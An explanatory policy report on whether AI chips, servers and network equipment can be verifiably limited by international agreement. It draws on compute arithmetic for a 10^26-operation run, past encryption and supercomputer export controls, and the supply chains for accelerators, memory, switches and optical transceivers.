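# Arms Control for AI Hardware: Whether Chips, Servers and Network Equipment Can Be Verifiably Limited

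## What an agreement on AI hardware would have to check

Arms control for AI hardware is a proposed way to limit the most advanced artificial intelligence. States would agree on rules for building or using powerful AI systems, and would check each other's compliance by monitoring the specialised chips, servers and network equipment those systems need. The idea is modelled on nuclear arms control, where inspectors count missiles and account for uranium, but it has not yet been put into practice for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals.

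One reason to check compliance is that a state that holds back alone may fall behind and still face the dangers it feared (AI that helps terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, or AI that escapes human control) from someone else's data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that rival states may refuse any limit unless they can confirm that others are observing it.

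### The machines

The chips are accelerators, processors that do the matrix arithmetic of AI very fast and in parallel. The best known are the graphics processors, or GPUs, from the American firm NVIDIA. A server, also called a node, holds several accelerators along with memory, network cards and the ordinary processors that prepare data and assign work. There are typically eight accelerators in a server built for the H100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2022 that researchers still use as a unit of measure.

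Very fast links join accelerators into a pod, which can work almost as one machine. A slower network of cards, switches and cables joins the pods into a cluster, which may fill a large building. Engineers call all these links the interconnect. In NVIDIA's current flagship, the Vera Rubin NVL72, the pod is a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors. Each accelerator can exchange about 3 terabytes of data a second with its neighbours in the rack, but only about 0.45 terabytes a second with everything outside it.

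That gap matters because different kinds of AI work put very different loads on the network. Training computes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. At each step, the cluster processes a batch of text, measures the error in the model's predictions, and calculates a small correction to every weight. Different groups of accelerators usually process different parts of the batch, so they have to combine their corrections before the next step can begin. A long run repeats this cycle many thousands of times, so heavy traffic between pods is normal in training.

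Inference means running the trained model. The questions going in and the answers coming out use little network capacity. One copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), but all the copies serving users can together use more computing power than training did.

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which is inference, but the result is a changed model, which is training. NVIDIA classes it as post-training because it follows the pre-training in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. Any agreement that permits inference and forbids training has to say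 whether reinforcement learning is allowed. The type of chip is seldom enough to classify the work, since most chips that run AI can also train it, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a halt to AI development, points out in its *Summary* of verification methods.

### Rules, and ways of checking them

Arms control usually means an agreement between states, often hostile ones, to limit weapons or other military capabilities. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps such an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes its purpose as increasing confidence that the other side is following the rules, usually by detecting violations, even when that side is a government with a large budget that is trying to cheat. *Verification methods for international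 AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds that verification should detect cheating before the cheater gains a meaningful advantage, and should be very likely to catch a real violation.

Checking usually begins with a declaration, in which the operator (the party whose hardware is being checked) states what hardware it holds or what that hardware is doing. The verifier then tests whether the declaration is correct and complete. With the host's consent, it can carry out on-site inspections, in which its staff enter a facility, count equipment, interview employees or install cameras. National technical means require little or no consent, because they cover what a state can learn by its own efforts from satellite images, customs records, financial intelligence or signs of heavy electricity use. Wasil and colleagues place methods that depend on the chips themselves in a separate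 group, which includes accelerators that report their own location.

Two institutional models already exist. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities as a third party. The IAEA does not punish breaches itself but refers apparent ones to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Most writers on AI also separate verification from enforcement. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, so a refusal need not defeat the system.

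States could use this machinery to verify quite different rules. The easiest to state is a ban on training runs that exceed a set total of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The United States once used such a threshold, but only for reporting. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

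A milder rule would require notice of large training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* sketches one version, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers confirms that notice before granting access. A rule requiring tests before deployment would allow training but keep a model out of wide use until its developer had measured, for example, how much it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The strictest rule, a halt, might cover one model whose risks nobody can yet manage, or all further development at the frontier.

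These rules differ in what a verifier must show. For a threshold or a halt, the verifier must show that no forbidden run is under way anywhere. A rule requiring notice needs similar evidence, because the obvious way to break it is to start a run without announcing it. For a rule requiring testing, the verifier must also establish that the model in use is the one that passed. But Baker and colleagues argue that much of the work is the same for all of these rules. The verifier has to find out which models, data and code passed through the large clusters, then run the relevant test. They restrict this claim to activity on the scale of thousands of accelerators over several months. They also warn that a rule can be perfectly verifiable and still miss its purpose. A limit on the number of operations, for example, may be a poor proxy for whether a model is dangerous.

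### Why hardware

Sastry and colleagues gave the standard argument for targeting hardware, which rests on four properties of computing power. It is detectable because a big cluster contains tens of thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts, and sits in a building with conspicuous cooling equipment and permits on file. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and while one user occupies it nobody else can use that capacity. It is quantifiable because people can count chips and look up their speeds. Its supply is concentrated because a handful of firms dominate the hardest steps of production.

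The other ingredients of AI compare badly on this list. An algorithm is an idea or a piece of code, and a trained model is a file of weights. Anyone with access to the file can easily copy it, and satellites can't detect the copying. Once a copy has left the developer's control, a few dozen chips may be enough to run it. Hardware controls are therefore most effective before a model exists, while training it still requires a large, visible facility. Afterwards they can at best limit how widely the model runs. An agreement could track electricity instead, but Baker and colleagues point out that electricity has countless other uses, so the checks would intrude on far more of ordinary life.

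The four properties call for some caution because the first and third describe capacity, while an arms-control rule usually concerns use. A row of accelerators looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering users' questions. Sastry and colleagues concede this, and also that some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites. Their statement that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified" is fair for a chip's rated speed but too generous for the work that a state's chips have done.

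### Denying and checking

Concentrated supply raises a separate problem, because people in this field use the word "chokepoint" for two different things that are easy to confuse.

A government with authority over a vital supplier can impose export controls without a rival's consent by forbidding the supplier to sell to that rival. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators this way, which is easier because most of the key firms are in its own territory or that of its allies. Arms control requires a point at which each rival lets the other inspect. Suppose one factory packages most of the world's accelerators. A government that can order it to stop shipments to a rival can use it as a chokepoint for export control, but the factory is useful for verification only if inspectors trusted by both governments can count the chips leaving for both countries.

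*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts checks on exported chips into three kinds: whether the chips are still where they should be, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone is using them for a prohibited purpose. It suggests that the same methods could help monitor future international agreements. That seems right for the technical tools, since a method that verifies a chip's location for one government could do so for two. But the proposed checks are meant to establish compliance with American law, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters, or accredited auditors would carry them out. The US government could use them to learn about chips in Asia, but they would give the Chinese government no information about a training run in Texas.

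Denying states access to chips can still help arms control. Scher and Thiergart observe that export controls keep accelerators in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to join an agreement. They also allow that an American lead, protected by export controls and very strong security for model weights, might make an international agreement unnecessary for a time. But a state cut off from foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own chip industry, whose output other states could not count. Which effect is larger probably depends on how developed the excluded state's chip industry already is.

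O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments would have less need to ban chip sales if they reliably knew how the chips were used, though they think the confidence required might be extremely high. Existing treaty proposals include checks more often than export controls. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten counted, seven include a registry of chip locations and three include export controls on AI chips.

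### A run of 10^26 operations

Suppose an agreement sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and a developer plans a run of that size over 90 days. How many accelerators would it take? Let one accelerator perform 10^15 operations a second at full speed and sustain 40% of that in practice. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Then

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 accelerators.

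That many chips would fill about 4,000 eight-chip servers. At the H100's maximum rating of 700 watts, the chips would draw more than 22 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

The speed is roughly that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. NVIDIA's specification lists nearly twice that, 1,979 trillion operations a second, but that figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Without it, the speed halves, according to NVIDIA's datasheet. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its own training run, is consistent with the 40%, reporting 38% to 43% on clusters of up to about 16,000 H100s. The calculation also assumes no long interruptions, a network fast enough to keep all the chips busy, and a single run without the failed experiments that usually come first.

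The 90-day training time is the loosest assumption. If the run took 180 days, the developer would need only 16,000 chips, so a limit on the size of a cluster does not by itself limit the size of a training run. For a given chip and utilisation, the run needs a fixed number of chip-hours, here about 69 million.

NVIDIA rates its newer Rubin accelerator at four times the H100's speed in the same number format, which brings the total down further, to about 8,000, or some 112 racks. With 8-bit numbers, the total would fall below 2,000 if utilisation held up and the model trained equally well. Better algorithms also reduce the computing that a given capability requires, and counting chips would not reveal that trend. The 10^26 figure is also no longer extreme. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, puts Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about five times that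 amount, and estimates that the computation used to train frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

To rule out such a run, a verifier would have to answer four questions. The first is how many accelerators exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million worldwide. The 32,000 chips needed for such a run are about one in 600 of that total. If the estimate were 1 per cent too low, and the uncounted chips performed like H100s, they would be enough for six such runs at once.

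The verifier also has to know where the chips are. The facilities Epoch AI had identified from public sources held only 15% of that stock, though it had looked only for large sites. Declarations and inspections should locate a much larger share.

The third question is what the chips are doing, which can't be determined from their location alone. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated how much training one site could do in a month, but the site could equally well spend that month on inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents outside estimates of how the largest developers divide their computing between research, training and inference. Such estimates are valuable to researchers, but they are hardly enough evidence for a government to accuse a rival.

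Finally, an agreement would have to check for anything the operator has not declared, such as a hidden cluster or an unreported job on a known one. Baker and colleagues argue that a cheater will go wherever detection is least likely, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it at the weakest point. Even an exact count of the world's accelerators would not be enough if inspectors did not know what the chips were computing.

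## How controls on software and on earlier computers fared

People who argue for limiting hardware usually assume that software is harder to control. Governments have tried to control both, mostly through export rules. These rules let one side deny something to another, so they test only part of what a treaty would need. But officials enforcing them must still define the controlled item and notice when it moves, as treaty inspectors would.

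### Encryption and hacking tools

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, which the US government had long classed with weapons. In practice, they could fairly easily export products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations, but seldom products with longer keys, so some sold a weaker version abroad.

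Officials could check whether software on open sale complied by examining the key length in a foreign customer's copy, but they couldn't see a file crossing a border. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called PGP, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years on the case and dropped it in 1996 without bringing charges. PGP's supporters also printed its source code as a book, which they could legally ship overseas, and volunteers there scanned the pages back into a computer.

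CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, an essay by the policy analyst James Lewis, dates the end of the export restrictions on encryption to 1999 and argues that they had been sending business to foreign software makers. The restrictions had some effect while they lasted, because most foreign customers used whatever encryption came with their browser, but they did little to stop anyone determined to get strong encryption.

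In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control tools for breaking into computers and phones. It defined "intrusion software" as software that evades a device's defences to take data from the device or change how it runs. The new controls covered the systems that create, deliver and command this software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They didn't cover the software itself, because anyone who took an infected phone abroad would then be exporting it.

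Security researchers objected that the rule on technical knowledge covered their own work. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often sends code that demonstrates it to the program's maker, who may be in another country. The same code would help an attacker. The United States proposed its version of the rule in 2015 and shelved it after heavy criticism. The member states added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in 2022. European governments had applied the entries much earlier, but their licensing offices knew little beyond what exporters chose to tell them. Much of the evidence about questionable sales came from other sources, such as the internal emails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, which a hacker published in 2015.

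### Model weights

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, added the weights of the most advanced AI models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, to its export controls. The new control left out any weights that a developer had made freely available, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. It also exempted any model that took less computing to train than the most advanced published one, so the threshold would rise as better open models appeared, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. With that exemption, BIS in effect conceded that there is little point in restricting weaker models once somebody has published a powerful one.

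Compliance with BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* would have depended largely on developers, who could classify their own models. The rule also required cloud companies to ask certain customers whether they intended to export a model. This approach was never tested, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in a legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not finished repealing it.

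On 12 June 2026 the department went much further, sending a letter that ordered Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide and even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The department first let certain trusted partners regain access, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law, because it applied to the use of a model rather than a transfer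 of technology.

The withdrawal was possible because both models were hosted, meaning that their weights stayed on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Users of a hosted model send questions over the internet and get back answers, but never receive the weights. To withdraw the model, the developer only has to stop those servers from responding, and anyone with an account can confirm that they have stopped.

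Published weights can't be recalled in this way. Each download is a complete copy that runs on its owner's machine without contacting the publisher. The publisher can take down its download page, but it can't delete the copies or identify everyone who has one. A leak has the same effect. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of LLaMA, a language model that leaked onto the message board 4chan despite Meta's attempts to limit access.

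So the most effective of these software controls worked through hardware, because the weights sat on machines controlled by one company under US jurisdiction. A rival government would have learned much less from the episode. It could see that the public service had stopped, but not whether Anthropic's staff were still running the models internally or whether somebody had copied the weights.

### Why chips looked more promising

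Lamberth and Scharre thought military AI would be hard to control, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a particular weapon. A total ban would therefore be impractical, and a narrower one would need careful definition. AI is also still emerging, and rules for emerging weapons tend not to match how the weapons are eventually used. Before the First World War, for example, states banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so Germany's first large chlorine attack, which released the gas from canisters, was technically allowed.

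Their third reason is that compliance is hard to verify. An autonomous weapon can look just like an ordinary one, because the difference is in the code. Inspectors could examine the code, but the host could change it as soon as they left, and a software update takes far less time than building another missile. Lamberth and Scharre consider several possible solutions. Devices could monitor the software continuously, although a routine update on the eve of a conflict might then look like a violation. States could instead regulate something visible, such as the size of drones or how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels. They could also restrict the computing hardware.

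Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a control on hardware could still work if a smuggler obtained a few hundred. This depends on chip production staying limited to a few producers and on how fast algorithms improve. The computing needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a fixed capability would need only about a hundredth as much computing after five years.

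Chip controls are much less effective once a trained model is in circulation, which can happen quickly. Open equivalents of GPT-3 and DALL·E, OpenAI's text and image generators, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggested that export controls on chips might need matching controls on trained models above a computing threshold. Two years later, the United States adopted roughly this policy and then declined to enforce it.

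Their reasoning about software fits the cases above well. On hardware, they mainly argue for denying chips to a rival rather than proposing a way for rivals to check each other.

### Safeguards inside the buyer's building

Supercomputers are the closest precedent for controlling AI hardware. In the 1970s and early 1980s they were rare, very large machines from companies such as Cray Research, useful for designing aircraft and simulating nuclear weapons. Once Japanese companies could make them too, the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 on a Supercomputer Safeguard Plan to control exports to most other countries.

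Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that export controls on high-performance computers were effective until the mid-to-late 1980s. The machines were difficult to acquire and use in secret because manufacturers built only a few, they were too big to hide easily, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help long after the purchase. Even then, American companies complained that Japan enforced the rules less strictly and let its manufacturers sell where American ones could not.

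BIS's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, a template from the 2000s, shows the safeguards a buyer had to sign by then. The buyer agreed to use the computer only for approved purposes, and never to design nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them. Its security staff had to monitor the computer around the clock, inspect programs where necessary, and keep usage logs for at least two years. Without US permission, the buyer could not upgrade the computer or combine it with others to make it more powerful, or let anyone run programs on it remotely. US officials could inspect the site at short notice, read the logs and analyse any software that had run there.

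Such rights would be useful to an inspector of AI data centres, and they show that a state or company will sometimes let foreigners examine what its computers are doing. But buyers accepted the terms because they wanted a machine that they could hardly get elsewhere. The buyer's government also got no right to inspect American laboratories in return. And the buyer's own staff, who did much of the daily monitoring, were in a good position to hide a violation.

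This method is still in use. In August 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* required exporters to have a signed safeguard plan to send high-performance computers to certain countries. Licences for AI chips going to China carry similar conditions, including one against unauthorised remote use. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls verifying the intended use there "structurally very difficult".

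### A threshold that kept moving

To apply the safeguards, officials had to define a supercomputer. In 1988 Congress set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations per second. (NVIDIA rates its H100 chip at about six million times that, though for less precise arithmetic.) In the 1990s regulators switched to MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which manufacturers calculated from a machine's design. Regulators then had to keep raising the threshold.

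| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 195 | Safeguards on American and Japanese exports |
| 1993 | 2,000 | The US definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Licences for Russia, China, India and others |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Licences for the same group, for all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Licences for countries such as Russia, China and India |

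The limit for civilian buyers in China rose 27-fold in six years. Industry lobbying contributed, and Johnston describes the changes of 1993 and 1995 as victories for supporters of more trade. But chips were also improving very quickly. In an official explanation from about 1999, BIS expected machines at the 1995 supercomputer level to be on sale in the tens of thousands within months, and single chips to pass that level soon afterwards. The threshold was in effect following the mass market, since the limit of 28,000 was just above the 26,000 rating of an eight-processor computer that the government expected to be widely available in early 2001.

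Critics in Congress and its audit office, the GAO, thought the government was giving up on controls too easily. The GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 relaxation relied on a Stanford University study that had not proved its claim that these computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them.

One reform made violations particularly hard to detect. From 1996, American exporters could sell computers below 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in Russia without a licence, and could decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, revealed that his ministry had bought several large American supercomputers for a well-known nuclear weapons laboratory. The seller, Silicon Graphics, had no licence, and said Russian officials had told it the machines were for environmental science.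 Johnston quotes Gary Milhollin, a campaigner for tighter controls, who told Congress that the United States would probably never have known about the sale if the minister had not boasted to the press.

The evidence on whether denial worked is less clear. Cray applied in 1990 to sell a supercomputer to India, but the deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review. By then India had built its own supercomputer and was selling it in competition with Cray. Trade groups called this a disaster. Supporters of controls replied that the delay had held back Indian nuclear weapons work, and that India would not have needed to build its own machine if it could have bought an equivalent elsewhere. Both sides may well be right, since the refusal seems to have delayed India's weapons work, and it also helped create a supplier outside American control.

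### Ordinary machines joined together

By the late 1990s, engineers could use commercial network equipment and free software to make ordinary computers work together on one problem. Without this, regulators might have kept up with faster chips. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported clusters of readily available parts rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for a single machine, and included a photograph of a cluster at an Indian research centre. The report concluded that the export control system was "ineffective" because a country could buy many uncontrolled computers and connect them itself.

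Clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and they were harder to run than to assemble. Some calculations could not be split between machines. But connecting the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and universities around the world were teaching the necessary programming.

GAO also collected 12 ideas for repairing the system, several of which have reappeared in proposals for AI. One was to control the switches and network cards that turned separate computers into a cluster. Officials and industry representatives thought this extremely difficult, if not impossible, because manufacturers all over the world made such parts cheaply. Some of the software needed for a cluster was already free on the internet. Another idea was to attach monitoring devices to exported machines. Officials said these required the buyer's cooperation and,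 even when working, could not show what the computer was being used for.

One more modest suggestion from Pentagon officials was to concentrate on traditional supercomputers with specialised processors, which could solve military problems that clusters could not. Experts put the whole market for these at about 300 machines a year. This part of the industry still looked much as it had in 1984, and officials still had some hope of controlling it.

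### How accelerators compare

The history of supercomputer safeguards therefore supports controls on physical equipment, but only while the equipment remains specialised. The safeguards worked when useful machines were rare and their owners depended on the manufacturers. They became much less effective once buyers could get similar performance from parts on general sale. Problems with measuring performance in MTOPS weakened the controls further, but a better formula would not have stopped anyone from building a cluster.

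Today's accelerators resemble early supercomputers in the ways that matter most for control. They are expensive, they come from a few suppliers, and office computers are no practical substitute for them in frontier training. As with supercomputers, any fixed performance limit soon goes out of date. Accelerators are also not completely distinct from other chips. Gaming GPUs do the same kind of arithmetic, though with less memory and slower links between chips. CSET's *A Growing Yard* points out that designers have been adding AI units to general-purpose processors, so some of these processors now fall under US export rules meant for AI chips.

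The biggest difference is that clustering, which was a way around the controls in 2000, is now the normal way to train a large model. Limiting the computing power of a single chip or server would repeat the mistake of the 1990s, so an agreement has to cover the total computing power that an operator can connect. The network might be easier to control this time because frontier clusters use much more specialised links than the ones in GAO's report, but training methods that need little communication between groups of chips could undo that advantage.

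A regulator could track a few hundred supercomputers a year individually, but there are now about 20 million accelerators.

Frontier AI also differs in that it has so far used more computing every year, which favours control, at least for a while. Many of the military programs that worried officials in the 1990s needed a roughly fixed amount. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments listed 172 that had run on machines rated at 28,000 MTOPS or less. Once ordinary computers passed that level, limits on supercomputers could no longer keep those programs out of reach. Cheap hardware does not catch up with frontier AI in the same way, but it does catch up with any particular capability, and better algorithms speed that up. A rule to slow the frontier could therefore stay useful for longer than one to keep a specific dangerous capability out of everyone's hands.

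China is also in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was. According to a joint American and Russian study that Johnston cites, Russia in 1991 could not yet manufacture the equivalent of the 386, a chip found in almost every American desktop computer at the time. China already designs and makes its own accelerators. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and that China is better at getting around such controls. Supercomputer buyers let American inspectors in because they could buy from few other places, and a government with its own chip factories would need a different reason to accept inspections.

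## Who makes the chips, servers and network equipment

No country yet builds a frontier AI system entirely from its own parts. A typical American system has chips that a Taiwanese company made with Dutch machines, memory from South Korea, and optical parts from a Chinese supplier. Some stages of production would be much more useful than others for verification.

### From silicon to server

Production starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. They cost $150 million to $400 million each, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The best of these, called immersion machines, sharpen the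 image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

The printing takes place in a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Foundries label their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more transistors fit into the same area. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 rounds of lithography. Each finished wafer holds many separate pieces of silicon, called dies, and the yield is the proportion that work.

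An accelerator also needs very fast memory. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies, and the stacks sit beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. In its comparison of Huawei and NVIDIA, Epoch AI assumes that NVIDIA alone takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. Its other estimates imply that Chinese factories make about 1%.

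Advanced packaging joins the processor to the memory. The dies sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with thousands of tiny wires. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerator joins two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM this way. NVIDIA designs the accelerator but does not manufacture it. TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry, makes the dies and does much of the packaging. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, build the servers and racks.

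Network cards connect the servers to switches, which direct data between machines. Inside a rack, data usually travels through copper wire, but between racks it goes through optical fibre. An optical transceiver at each end of the fibre turns electrical signals into light and back.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Latest share | Other uses | Time needed for a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Advanced chips for phones and computers | China: after 2030 |
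| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon (Japan) | ASML 90% | Most other modern chips | China: several years to reach volume production |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | TSMC 72.5% of foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Almost all electronics | China: after 2030 to match TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all between them | Few, mainly scientific computing | China: growing fast, but still well behind in 2030 |
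| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | TSMC is the largest | Other high-end processors | Probably a few years, because capacity is short |
| Accelerator design | NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon (US), Huawei (China) | NVIDIA 5.9 million chips, Huawei 1.5 million (2026 estimates) | Scientific computing | Huawei stays three to four years behind until at least 2030 |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan), Dell, Supermicro (US) | Spread over many firms | All data-centre servers | Probably months |
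| Ethernet switches for AI | Celestica (Canada), NVIDIA, Arista, Cisco (US) | Celestica and NVIDIA about 50% together, 2025 | Ordinary data centres | Rivals exist, but supply is tight for one to two years |
| Network cards | NVIDIA, Broadcom, AMD (US) | NVIDIA is the largest in AI | Ordinary servers | Rivals exist |
| Optical transceivers | Innolight, Eoptolink (China), Coherent (US) | Chinese firms about 60%, first quarter of 2026 | Telecoms, cloud services, energy companies | Years for factories outside Chinese control |

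Some of these shares cover far more than AI. TSMC's record 72.5% includes chips for phones and cars, so its share of accelerators is probably higher. The 72.5% figure comes from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* has almost the same figure, 73%. The other foundries are far behind, with Samsung at 7.1% and SMIC, China's largest, at 5.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

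### A more open market for networks

Most AI clusters connect their pods with either InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand is common in scientific supercomputing and comes almost entirely from NVIDIA, which bought the main manufacturer, Mellanox. Ethernet is the standard in offices and ordinary data centres, and many companies sell Ethernet equipment.

A training cluster needs a network with very short delays. InfiniBand lets a network card move data straight into another machine's memory in under 2 microseconds, without involving either machine's main processor. Ethernet can do the same in under 5 microseconds with an addition called RoCE. TrendForce's *InfiniBand vs Ethernet* (2025) puts the cost of the Ethernet hardware at about a third of InfiniBand's. In June 2025 an industry group, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, published a standard meant to close the remaining performance gap. The consortium's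 members include Broadcom and Microsoft as well as Huawei and Alibaba.

Ethernet has overtaken InfiniBand in AI clusters. It accounted for more than two thirds of their switch sales in 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026). Celestica, a Canadian manufacturer, and NVIDIA together had about half of those Ethernet sales, with Arista third. HPE, which owns the network company Juniper, won new customers, and other firms were trying to enter the market. Dell'Oro Group found that in the second quarter of 2026 Celestica was still just ahead of NVIDIA, while Cisco had gained the most share and ranked fourth.

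A buyer who can't get switches from one company can try several others, though all are short of supplies, while there are fewer good alternatives to NVIDIA's accelerators. Fewer companies make the chips inside the switches. TrendForce compares leading models from Broadcom, NVIDIA, Marvell and Cisco, all American firms that depend on TSMC for manufacturing. But Alibaba plans a switch chip as fast as Broadcom's best in 2025, and Huawei has developed a complete network system for its accelerators.

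AI network equipment is hard to tell from the ordinary kind. The current version of RoCE puts standard internet headers on the data so that ordinary Ethernet switches and routers can forward it. The same model of switch can therefore serve a training cluster or a bank. Market researchers separate the two by where the switch is used. A "back-end" network connects servers full of accelerators to each other, and a "front-end" network connects them to everything else. An inspector in the building could make that distinction, but a customs officer could not make it by looking at a crate.

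Port speed is, for now, a useful clue that a switch is meant for AI. Switches with 800-gigabit-per-second ports made up the vast majority of Ethernet switches sold for AI back-end networks in late 2025. But top port speeds have doubled about every two years, from 400 gigabits in 2021 to 1,600 in 2025, and ordinary data centres eventually buy the faster models too. A fixed speed limit would probably go out of date, much as the supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s did.

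Network equipment inside a pod is more distinctive than the equipment between pods, so rules on traffic between pods would mostly apply to the least distinctive equipment. Inside the pod, NVIDIA's NVLink and Huawei's UnifiedBus connect accelerators directly and have little use elsewhere. Huawei relies on such links to make up for weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 accelerators, compared with 72 in an NVIDIA rack. The company plans pods of 8,192, although Epoch AI points out that distant chips in a pod that large would have to share slower connections.

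### Why transceivers give China leverage

Other countries depend on China for optical transceivers, a reversal of the usual pattern. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) reports that eight of the ten largest suppliers are Chinese and that a single cluster of NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators needs nearly 18,500 transceivers.

Estimates of the shares differ. Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) gives Innolight, the largest supplier, 34% of the market for data-centre optical components in the first quarter of 2026, or $2.6 billion out of $7.7 billion. Counterpoint Research gives it 27% of the transceiver market. Chinese suppliers together have about 60% of revenue according to Cignal AI, about two thirds of the market according to Counterpoint, and 56% of manufacturing capacity according to TrendForce, as Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes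 import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* reports.

American companies such as Coherent and Lumentum have competing technology but too few factories. Applied Optoelectronics, another American supplier, sold $81 million of these components in the quarter when Innolight sold $2.6 billion. Cignal AI thinks that Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer, would need years to replace the three main Chinese firms. If Beijing stopped exports, American cloud companies could be left with accelerators they could not connect.

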